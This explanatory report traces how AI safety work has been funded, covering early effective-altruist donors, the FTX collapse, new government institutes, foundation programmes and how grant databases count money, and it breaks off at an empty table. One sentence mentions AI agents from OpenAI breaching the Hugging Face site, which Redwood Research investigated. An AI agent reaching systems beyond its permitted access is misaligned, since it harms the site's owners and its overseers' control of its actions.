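# Mainstream philanthropy and government money in AI safety since 2023

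## How AI safety was paid for before 2023

AI safety, in the narrow sense, is research, policy work and training meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, such as people losing control of systems more capable than themselves, or someone using such a system to kill on a mass scale. Until 2023, a few rich donors paid for most of this work. Nearly all of them had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. AI has since become front-page news and a topic of summits. This raises the question of whether governments, ordinary foundations, AI companies and newly rich donors now pay for AI safety too, and how the older donors should respond if so.

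A second, related body of work, on AI and society, deals with AI's effects on jobs, rights, democracy, education and culture. Some funders call this safety too, so a foundation can announce a large programme for "safe AI" without paying for any research on loss of control. The two kinds of work overlap in places, since mass unemployment or political deepfakes could destabilise a country enough to make a catastrophe more likely. But they mostly have different staff and donors, and adding their funding together makes the narrow field look much better funded than it is.

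EA donors care about the difference because of neglectedness, meaning how little money and effort a problem already receives. They treat neglectedness as a sign of how much additional work would achieve, because they reason that the first people to work on a problem find the easiest gains. Counterfactual value, a related idea, is what a grant achieves beyond what would have happened without it. If a science ministry would have paid for a laboratory anyway, a donor who pays first mostly saves the ministry money. New money crowds out other funders when it leads them to give less to the same work, and crowds them in when it leads them to give more.

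### From two institutes to a $30 million grant

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending across the whole field at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme. Much of the growth in small technical projects came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, which had received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015 and passed money on to researchers.

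These early figures add up the budgets of groups that explicitly set out to reduce the risk of human extinction or ruin from superintelligent machines. Money is counted when the work happened, which can be a year or more after the donor's announcement. The estimates for companies are much rougher. They were made by asking around about how much time each researcher spent on safety and counting a full-time person as $300,000. A researcher who left a nonprofit for OpenAI could therefore add ten times their old cost to the field's measured funding while doing the same work.

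Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, changed the scale of AI safety funding. Its grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants, mostly direct the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It started cautiously, giving MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the institute's research. It then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute got $1,995,425 in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

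That same month Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, less than two years old, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. The grant bought no shares, but it gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance work. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy made the grant more for this partnership than for the work the money would fund. It argued that if AI able to transform the world arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so it was worth having some influence at OpenAI. The page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy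 and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People still disagree about whether the grant did good or harm.

The OpenAI grant also distorts the statistics. Open Philanthropy's AI safety awards for 2017 total roughly $43 million with the grant included, while in February of that year AI Impacts had forecast $10.5 million of spending for the entire field. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the forecast came before the grant and would have spread it over three years anyway. The rest depends on what counts as safety spending. OpenAI spent most of its budget on ordinary AI research, and the $30 million grant bought Open Philanthropy a board seat, so counting all of it as safety spending overstates the total.

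Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, became the second large donor. *Timeline of AI safety* dates his backing for the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports researchers, to 2017. In 2019 he began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several evaluators independently estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant, and software turns their estimates into a proposed split. Smaller applicants could turn to the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and pools money from several donors for one team to distribute. Its typical AI safety grant was about $25,000, enough for one person to study or do research for some months, compared with $100,000 at Tallinn's fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. Around 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open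 Philanthropy, so funding was less diverse than the number of funders suggests.

### The FTX year

For nine months in 2022, a third donor seemed set to outspend the other two. Sam Bankman-Fried had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to give it away according to effective altruist principles. His FTX Future Fund launched that February and, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Future Fund* on the movement's main forum, planned to grant at least $100 million by the end of the year, and potentially up to $1 billion.

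By late June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million of that, over 76 grants, compared with $30 million for biological risks and $34 million for effective altruism itself. The fund was notable for its speed. It gave more than 100 people, whose names it kept private, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to hand out as they saw fit, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. More than half of the AI money went through these people. A three-week open call drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants. By August the AI total had reached roughly $32 million.

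*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* relays a much higher New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. The largest item is the $500 million that FTX put into the AI company Anthropic in 2021, according to the Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). Without that share purchase, about $30 million remains for everyone else, which is consistent with the lower figure.

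FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw deposits it no longer had. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Within days of the bankruptcy, Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, described him as a major donor to AI safety. The fund's staff had already quit. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had hired people or signed leases relying on those promises.

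Grantees who had already received their money faced the risk of clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands the return of certain payments to share among creditors. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* explains that the estate could generally seek payments made in the 90 days before the filing, and had two years to bring claims. US law lets an estate reach further back where fraud is involved, and FTX's lawyers looked well beyond the 90 days. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that in October 2023 they asked a court for records on at least $6.5 million that FTX had paid during 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco.

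Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several of the movement's main organisations, made the largest known settlement among EA groups. *EV updates* gives the sum as $26,786,503, all that its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022. Little of that had been for AI safety research. Most of the American charity's share had gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and local groups, and to Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser (an organisation that recommends grants to wealthy donors).

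Safety groups fared unevenly after FTX collapsed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from FTX, most of it unspent, and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it planned to return it. BERI returned all of its FTX money after a settlement. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, was in a worse position because it had spent nearly all of its roughly $4 million by the time of the crash. The FTX estate sued, and Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and paid lawyers a further 15%. Its annual budget fell from around $8 million to $3 million. For most other grantees, the threat of being sued ended in November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* lists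 the exceptions: grantees the estate had already sued and those who had signed an agreement to extend the time limit. Grantees outside the United States might also face longer limits under local law.

The Anthropic shares, meanwhile, rose in value, and in 2024 the estate sold about two-thirds of them for $884 million, according to Marginal Revolution. The sale raised more than 27 times what the Future Fund had granted for AI safety, and the proceeds went towards repaying creditors.

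### What was left

The table gathers the yearly estimates up to the first year after the crash.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending, almost all at two institutes (AI Impacts) |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending by explicit AI safety programmes (AI Impacts) |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same, at more than 50 organisations (AI Impacts) |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast made before the OpenAI grant (AI Impacts) |
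| 2019 | about $40 million | Money from effective altruist donors, from Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | The philosopher Toby Ord's range in the book *The Precipice* |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Awards by Open Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |

These rows are not a consistent series, because the early ones count what organisations spent, including rough guesses for companies, while the 2023 row counts what three donors awarded. Open Philanthropy also often records a multi-year grant all at once, so its annual totals fluctuate. But the growth is too large to result only from these differences in method.

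Of the $80 million for 2023, about $46 million came from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from Tallinn's fund and a little over $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. One couple's fortune, given through Open Philanthropy, therefore supplied more than half. Tallinn supplied most of the rest, so it is a slight exaggeration to say the field had one donor. But with FTX gone, a group that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to ask for a large grant.

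Besides donors, AI companies paid for safety work through their own teams. Four companies together spent an estimated $32 million a year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is based on rough headcounts multiplied by salaries, then doubled to cover overheads and computing. Universities added perhaps $1 million a year that did not trace back to effective altruist funders. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation started a two-year, $20 million programme on safe AI systems, of which Open Philanthropy paid $5 million.

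OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and it had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Both the institute and the center had relied on money from the earlier donors. In November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm, at a summit the British government held at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body to test advanced models.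 In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Once legislators took an interest, the legal form of a nonprofit began to matter more. The two main forms in American law are the 501(c)(3) and the 501(c)(4), named after paragraphs of the tax code. Research institutes and most foundations are 501(c)(3)s, which can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only a little. A group that wants to push hard for a particular bill needs to be a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely but has to find donors willing to give without a tax deduction.

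### Who counts as mainstream

A mainstream funder is a government, foundation or donor whose giving did not originate in the effective altruism movement. The British treasury clearly qualifies and Open Philanthropy clearly does not, but Vitalik Buterin is hard to classify.

Buterin resembles a mainstream donor in that he made his money as a co-founder of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and has given to many causes. But his AI money has gone where effective altruists' money goes. He gave $4 million to MIRI in 2021 and $1 million to Lightcone in 2023. He also pays for fellowships at the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) introduced the first winners, eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, all to work on "AI existential safety". A panel of 25 academics chose them from almost 100 applicants. His AI giving is outside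 money if classified by the source of his fortune, but it looks like EA money if classified by its purpose or by who else funds the same groups.

How Buterin is classified matters because his gift was so large. In 2021, he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a paper value of about $665 million, several times what all the donors in the table together awarded in any year. Classifying him as mainstream would mean that the largest mainstream gift to a group working on AI risk arrived more than a year before ChatGPT. If he is instead grouped with the effective altruists, the field looks more dependent on a few like-minded donors than the grant databases suggest, because the institute had not yet paid out most of his gift when FTX collapsed.

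## Three views on whether mainstream money has arrived

Buterin, a large donor, is one example of a wider problem with classifying funders. People who look at AI safety's finances since 2023 disagree about whether outsiders now pay for the work, and much of the disagreement comes from how they classify the funders. Some see governments taking over from philanthropists. Others see the same donors as in 2022, with more money to give. Still others think the big foundations did arrive, but to address AI's current effects on people rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

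### Governments joined in

The optimists begin with the field's fragility after FTX collapsed, when two donors supplied most of its grants. Several governments then put money into the field between 2023 and 2025. Canada and Australia followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes, and the European Union opened an AI Office. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, began a programme called Safeguarded AI. By the optimists' count, government funding has exceeded philanthropy since around 2023. Britain has provided about $159 million of that government funding through the AI Security Institute and its predecessor taskforce, slightly more than Tallinn's fund has granted in total.

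The number of independent funders matters as much to this argument as the sums. One couple can change its mind and a cryptocurrency exchange can fail in a week, but the British, Canadian and Australian governments set their budgets separately. Governments also paid for work that private donors had funded only lightly. Most of the recorded money for testing whether models have dangerous abilities dates from 2024 and 2025, and most of that came from governments. Governments played almost no part in the field's early history, but since 2024 they have been nearly as active as researchers and companies, counting institutes, summits and laws.

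Some optimists also point to venture capitalists, who have backed companies that sell AI security tools or study the inner workings of models. But investors expect a return, so their money is hard to compare with grants.

It is less clear what the governments think they are buying. The new names of the British and American institutes suggest that they lean towards security and standards. A ministry that pays to learn whether a model can break into a company's network is funding work that people worried about catastrophe also want. But the ministry may want it for ordinary cybersecurity, which may not give it a reason to fund research on losing control of AI.

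### The same donors with more money

Someone raising next year's budget for a small safety nonprofit sees the situation differently. Most of the large funders they could approach are older than ChatGPT: Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, Tallinn's fund, and Macroscopic (formerly Polaris Ventures), a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. All but Tallinn's fund are growing fast. In 2026 Coefficient Giving is more than doubling its AI safety grants, and Longview and Macroscopic are at least tripling theirs.

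People who hold this view accept that total funding has grown but deny that public attention has brought in many new donors. Millions of people have read about the dangers of AI since 2022, some of them very rich, but few of the rich ones have become large donors to AI safety. If that is right, total funding can rise steeply while the field still depends on the same few people.

New grantmakers may also be distributing money from existing funders. Lightcone Commons, a grants programme announced in 2026, gets its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, started making grants in 2026 and receives money from Coefficient Giving.

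Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives an example of this dependence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, gets its main support from a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which already dominated the field's funding before ChatGPT was released. Investigating an AI company's accident sounds like work that a state or an industry body would pay for.

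The big exception is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and has begun to make grants. Its money comes from AI wealth, which is also where most people expect the next growth in funding to come from. When a company first sells shares to the public, its staff and early investors can sell their holdings and give away some of the proceeds. Stan ties the next wave of safety funding to two such listings. Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?* also predicts historically large increases in giving to AI safety. This money comes from AI companies having become valuable and has little to do with public worry about AI.

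Schmidt Sciences is hard to reconcile with the view that mainstream money has not arrived. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund it, and it pays academics to do AI safety research, although most of its AI giving goes to beneficial uses of AI and to making AI more capable. It is a mainstream funder by any reasonable definition. Those who hold this view can only answer that few other funders are like it.

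### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, agrees that a few longstanding donors pay for the field, but he accuses them of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported in November 2025 his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on this effort.

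Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt for this, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement is top-down and has no real popular base. Weiss-Blatt also blames the press. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) argues that a documentary that presents a pioneering computer scientist and a prophet of extinction as equals lends weight to baseless claims.

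The charge is most persuasive on how donors' money reaches officials and the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The spending produced a supply of trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in automated systems and is no ally of Sacks, gives an example in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024.

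Some safety groups now pay directly for public attention, so many viewers came across the subject because a donor had paid someone to raise it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. A fellowship in Berkeley asked experienced video-makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society for eight weeks. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects.

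The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar accusation about a single event. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence that more than a hundred million people read within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before joining any AI company and timed his warning with its support. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems sincere, so his complaint is more about publicity than deceit.

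In response, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could do enormous good but also posed unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on both the benefits and the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more pointedly that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. A rich person's belief in a risk is also not evidence against it.

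Surveys back Adelstein's first point. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Seismic has an interest in finding a gap in awareness for marketers to fill, so its finding alone would be weak evidence. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters felt worse about AI, on balance, than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. It notes that job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank relatively high among their worries. If donors spent a billion dollars to make Americans afraid of extinction, the spending had little of its intended effect. It may still have made Americans more negative about AI in general, which a ranking of worries cannot rule out.

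Sacks's evidence on public opinion is weak. He cites polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributes the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries also differ in politics, press and recent economic growth. Showing that donors caused the gap would require evidence that American opinion shifted after the campaigns began, or shifted most among the people they reached.

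Donors also fund opposition to AI safety advocates. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, have attacked the advocates as "doomers" with backing from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump, and Sacks has since launched one too. They accuse the advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied to The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but conceded a "real risk" that many of them are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt the companies.

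Critics on the left suspect almost the opposite of what Sacks does. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares the heads of AI companies to tobacco executives. It argues that, rather than conspiring, they probably noticed how well the extinction story worked on politicians and journalists and then promoted it.

### Foundations that chose a different subject

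The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, was unusually open about its priorities when it announced AI grants in December 2023 meant to put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* (2023) reports that the network had commissioned focus groups to guide the choice. Participants wanted it to deal first with racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property protection.

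In October 2025 Omidyar joined Ford, Mellon, MacArthur and six other American foundations in Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. The MacArthur Foundation lists the initiative's five subjects as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The examples given for security are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending, which fall outside AI safety in the narrow sense. People who say that mainstream philanthropy has begun to fund work on AI, but not on safety in that sense, have this kind of programme in mind.

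One of the two reasons its leaders give is urgency. In *Overcoming Disruption by Reacting, Reexamining, and Reimagining the Future*, MacArthur's president, Palfrey (2026), describes a world in which AI often replaces human thinking instead of improving it and commonly produces deepfakes, disinformation and plagiarism, harms that people can already see.

Their other reason is that they want more people to have a say in decisions about AI. At the launch, Palfrey said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders. In Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*, Omidyar's president, Michele Jawando, said that one or two people were deciding how the world should use AI and that the foundations wanted to include more people. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* traces public anxiety about AI to the question of who gets a say in how it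 is built and used. When the call opened in September 2026, Humanity AI's executive director, Beth Goldberg, invited communities living with AI's consequences to "set the agenda" (Humanity AI, 2026).

These funders spend little time arguing against work on extinction. AlgorithmWatch does, in a position paper that accepts long-term risks as real but objects to how effective altruists and longtermists weigh them. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. The paper begins with what it calls technological determinism. AlgorithmWatch argues that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to control it.

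AlgorithmWatch then criticises how longtermists calculate risk. If a disaster would wipe out an almost unlimited number of future people, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm that affects only the living. But that 1% comes from expert opinion about something without precedent, not from observed frequencies. The method also gives more weight to dangers with short, simple causes. AlgorithmWatch describes a longer chain of events in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and the world can no longer respond to existential threats. It considers this about as plausible as a misaligned AI and says longtermists give it far less attention.

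Its last objection is that the calculation isn't neutral, because adding up expected benefits assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. Many moral views deny this. Ranking extinction first still seems uncontroversial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad.

The objection about future generations is less damaging than it looks, because the case for AI safety doesn't depend on them. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of spending even for someone who gives no weight to the unborn. The objection to the 1% itself is harder to answer, since changing it to 0.01% makes the total a hundred times smaller and no experiment can determine which is right. This uncertainty is a reason to distrust precise rankings of causes, but it gives no particular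 reason to think the risk is low.

The democratic argument is weakened because the foundations decide which subjects count, much as Moskovitz's grantmakers do. Humanity AI asks communities to set the agenda, but its open call accepts proposals in only three areas: education, labour and the economy, and the arts and humanities. Citizens mainly worried about losing control of AI could not easily apply. The foundations can reply that people in surveys and focus groups rank these subjects well ahead of extinction, so their choices are at least closer to what the public says it wants.

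### What the disagreement turns on

Whether mainstream money has arrived depends largely on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition covering any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but at odds with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk. On that definition, Humanity AI's grants against biased lending software count as AI safety funding and mainstream money has plainly arrived, but the grants hardly count on a narrower definition.

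The boundary between work on catastrophic risks and work on documented harms is blurred. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 20 foundations, supports groups that work to make AI "safe and fair for everyone". An earlier pledge, described in the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, put workers' rights alongside "interpretability", which is also the name of a central branch of technical safety research. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. The coalition promises AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair". Still, the two communities developed separately. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community focused on catastrophe formed through online forums, career advice, forecasting and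 prize competitions, while others worked in parallel on documented harms.

Whether to count state budgets depends on what is being measured. Most of Britain's $159 million is the launch budget of the taskforce that became its institute. An institute that hires its own testers is spending money on safety, and AI Impacts counted the salaries of company researchers in the same way, but independent researchers cannot apply for that money. These budgets belong in an estimate of how much safety work is going on, but should mostly be left out when judging how easily a nonprofit could replace Coefficient Giving's funding. Joint programmes such as the Alignment Project are harder to classify. Governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists all pay into this British-led fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. AlgorithmWatch cites it as a sign that the extinction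 story has captured resources, while the optimists would cite it as a sign that mainstream money has arrived.

AI-company wealth is just as hard to classify. An Anthropic employee who joined an effective altruism group at university and now gives away shares is the kind of donor the field already had, but with newly acquired wealth. An OpenAI engineer who first thinks about philanthropy after a stock-market listing looks more like a newcomer. The institutions are also hard to classify, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to the OpenAI nonprofit years before its foundation had anything to give. If all this money counts as mainstream, the field may soon have plenty of it, though from companies whose conduct safety groups are supposed to criticise.

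Finally, people disagree about what caused the growth. It could be the public attention that followed ChatGPT, the rising value of AI shares, or the years that older donors spent persuading officials. These overlapped, so timing can't separate them. Some of the foundations' work also predates ChatGPT. The European fund has made grants since 2020, and in August 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* described a Ford-backed fund against algorithmic bias towards disabled people and a MacArthur official who already oversaw AI grants. The causes are even harder to separate for governments. A minister who set up an institute in 2023 may have acted because ChatGPT was in the news, or on the advice of someone whose training Moskovitz had paid for, or both.

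## What the grant records show

No official body tracks AI safety funding, so people have compiled their own records. The debate over mainstream money draws on four of these: a table of funders, a database of grants, a list of events in the field's history and a map of campaign groups. They differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because their compilers chose to include different things.

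### How the counts work

Manifund, an online platform where anyone can post a project and donors fund it in public, publishes the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people looking for grants. The edition of 1 November 2026 lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and will probably give in 2026. Manifund adds up a funder's grants if they are published, and otherwise relies on job adverts, private messages and extrapolation. Its figure of $200 million for Longview Philanthropy in 2026 comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Its figure of $100 million for the Astralis Foundation, a British non-profit that pools donors' money for work in Asia and Europe, comes from a job posting.

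Such estimates change a lot. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview at $350 million, a figure obtained by doubling the first-half growth of a running total on Longview's website. By November the estimate had fallen to $200 million. The estimate for Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million after the fund announced its actual grants.

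Manifund launched Trace, a database of individual grants, in August 2026. By November it held $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Automated processes collect most of the data from funders' websites, American tax filings and similar records. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the grants' cause labels, and that some may be wrong. Where funders don't report, Manifund enters its own "best guesses". One such funder is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors and specialises in urgent gaps. Individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million that Trace attributes to it. Trace puts the fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, while Manifund's Bulletin puts it at $40 million. Britain's AI Security Institute is the only government body among Trace's listed sources.

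The claim that governments have overtaken philanthropists comes from the optimists' count, a hand-built list of 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026. It includes 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million, about $335 million of it since the start of 2024. The list defines "grant" loosely enough to include Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce, Canada's C$50 million over five years and Australia's A$29.9 million over four, each as a single item. The rule for Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropist, is stricter. Its annual totals are left out of the itemised sum to avoid counting the same money twice, so the sum includes an Open Philanthropy grant only if the compiler entered it separately.

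Weiss-Blatt started with campaign groups and traced their money back to donors. The billion-dollar figure that Sacks took from this work covers efforts to study existential risk as well as efforts to reduce it, according to Roytburg's article in Fortune (2025). Much of these donors' money pays for technical research that few people will hear about, so the figure is a poor measure of spending on publicity. Weiss-Blatt's map also can't show how much money has come from outside this group of donors, because it would leave out recipients such as a university laboratory that has a ministry grant and takes no position on moratoriums.

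### Pledges, payments and missing grants

Most of the large figures are commitments, which can be made years before the money is paid. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI's progress. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a dated list of donations of $70,000 or more, shows a matching entry of $22,732,096 for October 2026, almost exactly a third of that amount. A count of commitments would put the full $68 million in 2026, while a count of payments would spread it over three years at about $23 million a year.

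Redwood Research's new support is structured similarly, with more than $70 million over two years. That may be why Stan put Redwood's grant at $36 million, roughly one year's worth. When a funder signs many multi-year grants in a single year, as Coefficient Giving has in 2026, the field's income appears to jump and may then appear to fall, even if the grantees' budgets rise steadily.

Some announced money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign of the money, and the plan no longer appears on the foundation's website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew one of its 2026 recommendations days after announcing it.

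The OpenAI Foundation's giving is a much larger uncertainty. Manifund estimates it at $250 million for 2026, starting from more than $130 million of "AI resilience" grants that the foundation said in June it was working to finalise. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, including medical research, which was still less than Manifund's estimate for AI safety alone.

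Unpublished grants push the totals the other way. Manifund found three large Coefficient Giving grants missing from the funder's public database: the support for Redwood; $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants Coefficient's main AI fund had listed for 2026 so far, which were worth $240.6 million.

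The same money can also be counted twice. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, some of which may be counted in both funders' rows. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, which also has a row. Any double counting has little effect on the totals, because deleting the rows for BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund (the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) would lower the 2026 sum by $68 million, or less than 4%.

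Passing money from one funder to another does more to distort a count of independent funders. The research group FAR.AI received over $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its principal supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy had put $55 million into founding the Georgetown centre in 2019, so two of those four supporters have drawn heavily on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

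Finally, funders' totals often include other causes. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 combines $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund called Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page says the second fund is for work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, and names AI and bioengineering as the fund's main concerns. Some of the $85 million therefore probably supports people who work on pandemics.

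Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training in 2025, and a separate $65 million for biosecurity. Using the $351 million figure would lower Manifund's total for the year by a tenth. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 also covers other causes, since it is the most the group plans to give to all its interests, including animal welfare.

### What share is mainstream?

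The rows of Manifund's table add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026. Despite the errors described above, the table is good enough to test how much the answer depends on which funders count as mainstream.

Schmidt Sciences is easy to classify, and so is the GTR AI Safety Fund, judging by the source of its money. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. The OpenAI Foundation and other holders of AI-company wealth are harder to classify. Longview and Astralis are harder still, because they channel other people's money, and a donor who takes their advice may have no other tie to effective altruism.

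| Funders counted as mainstream | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
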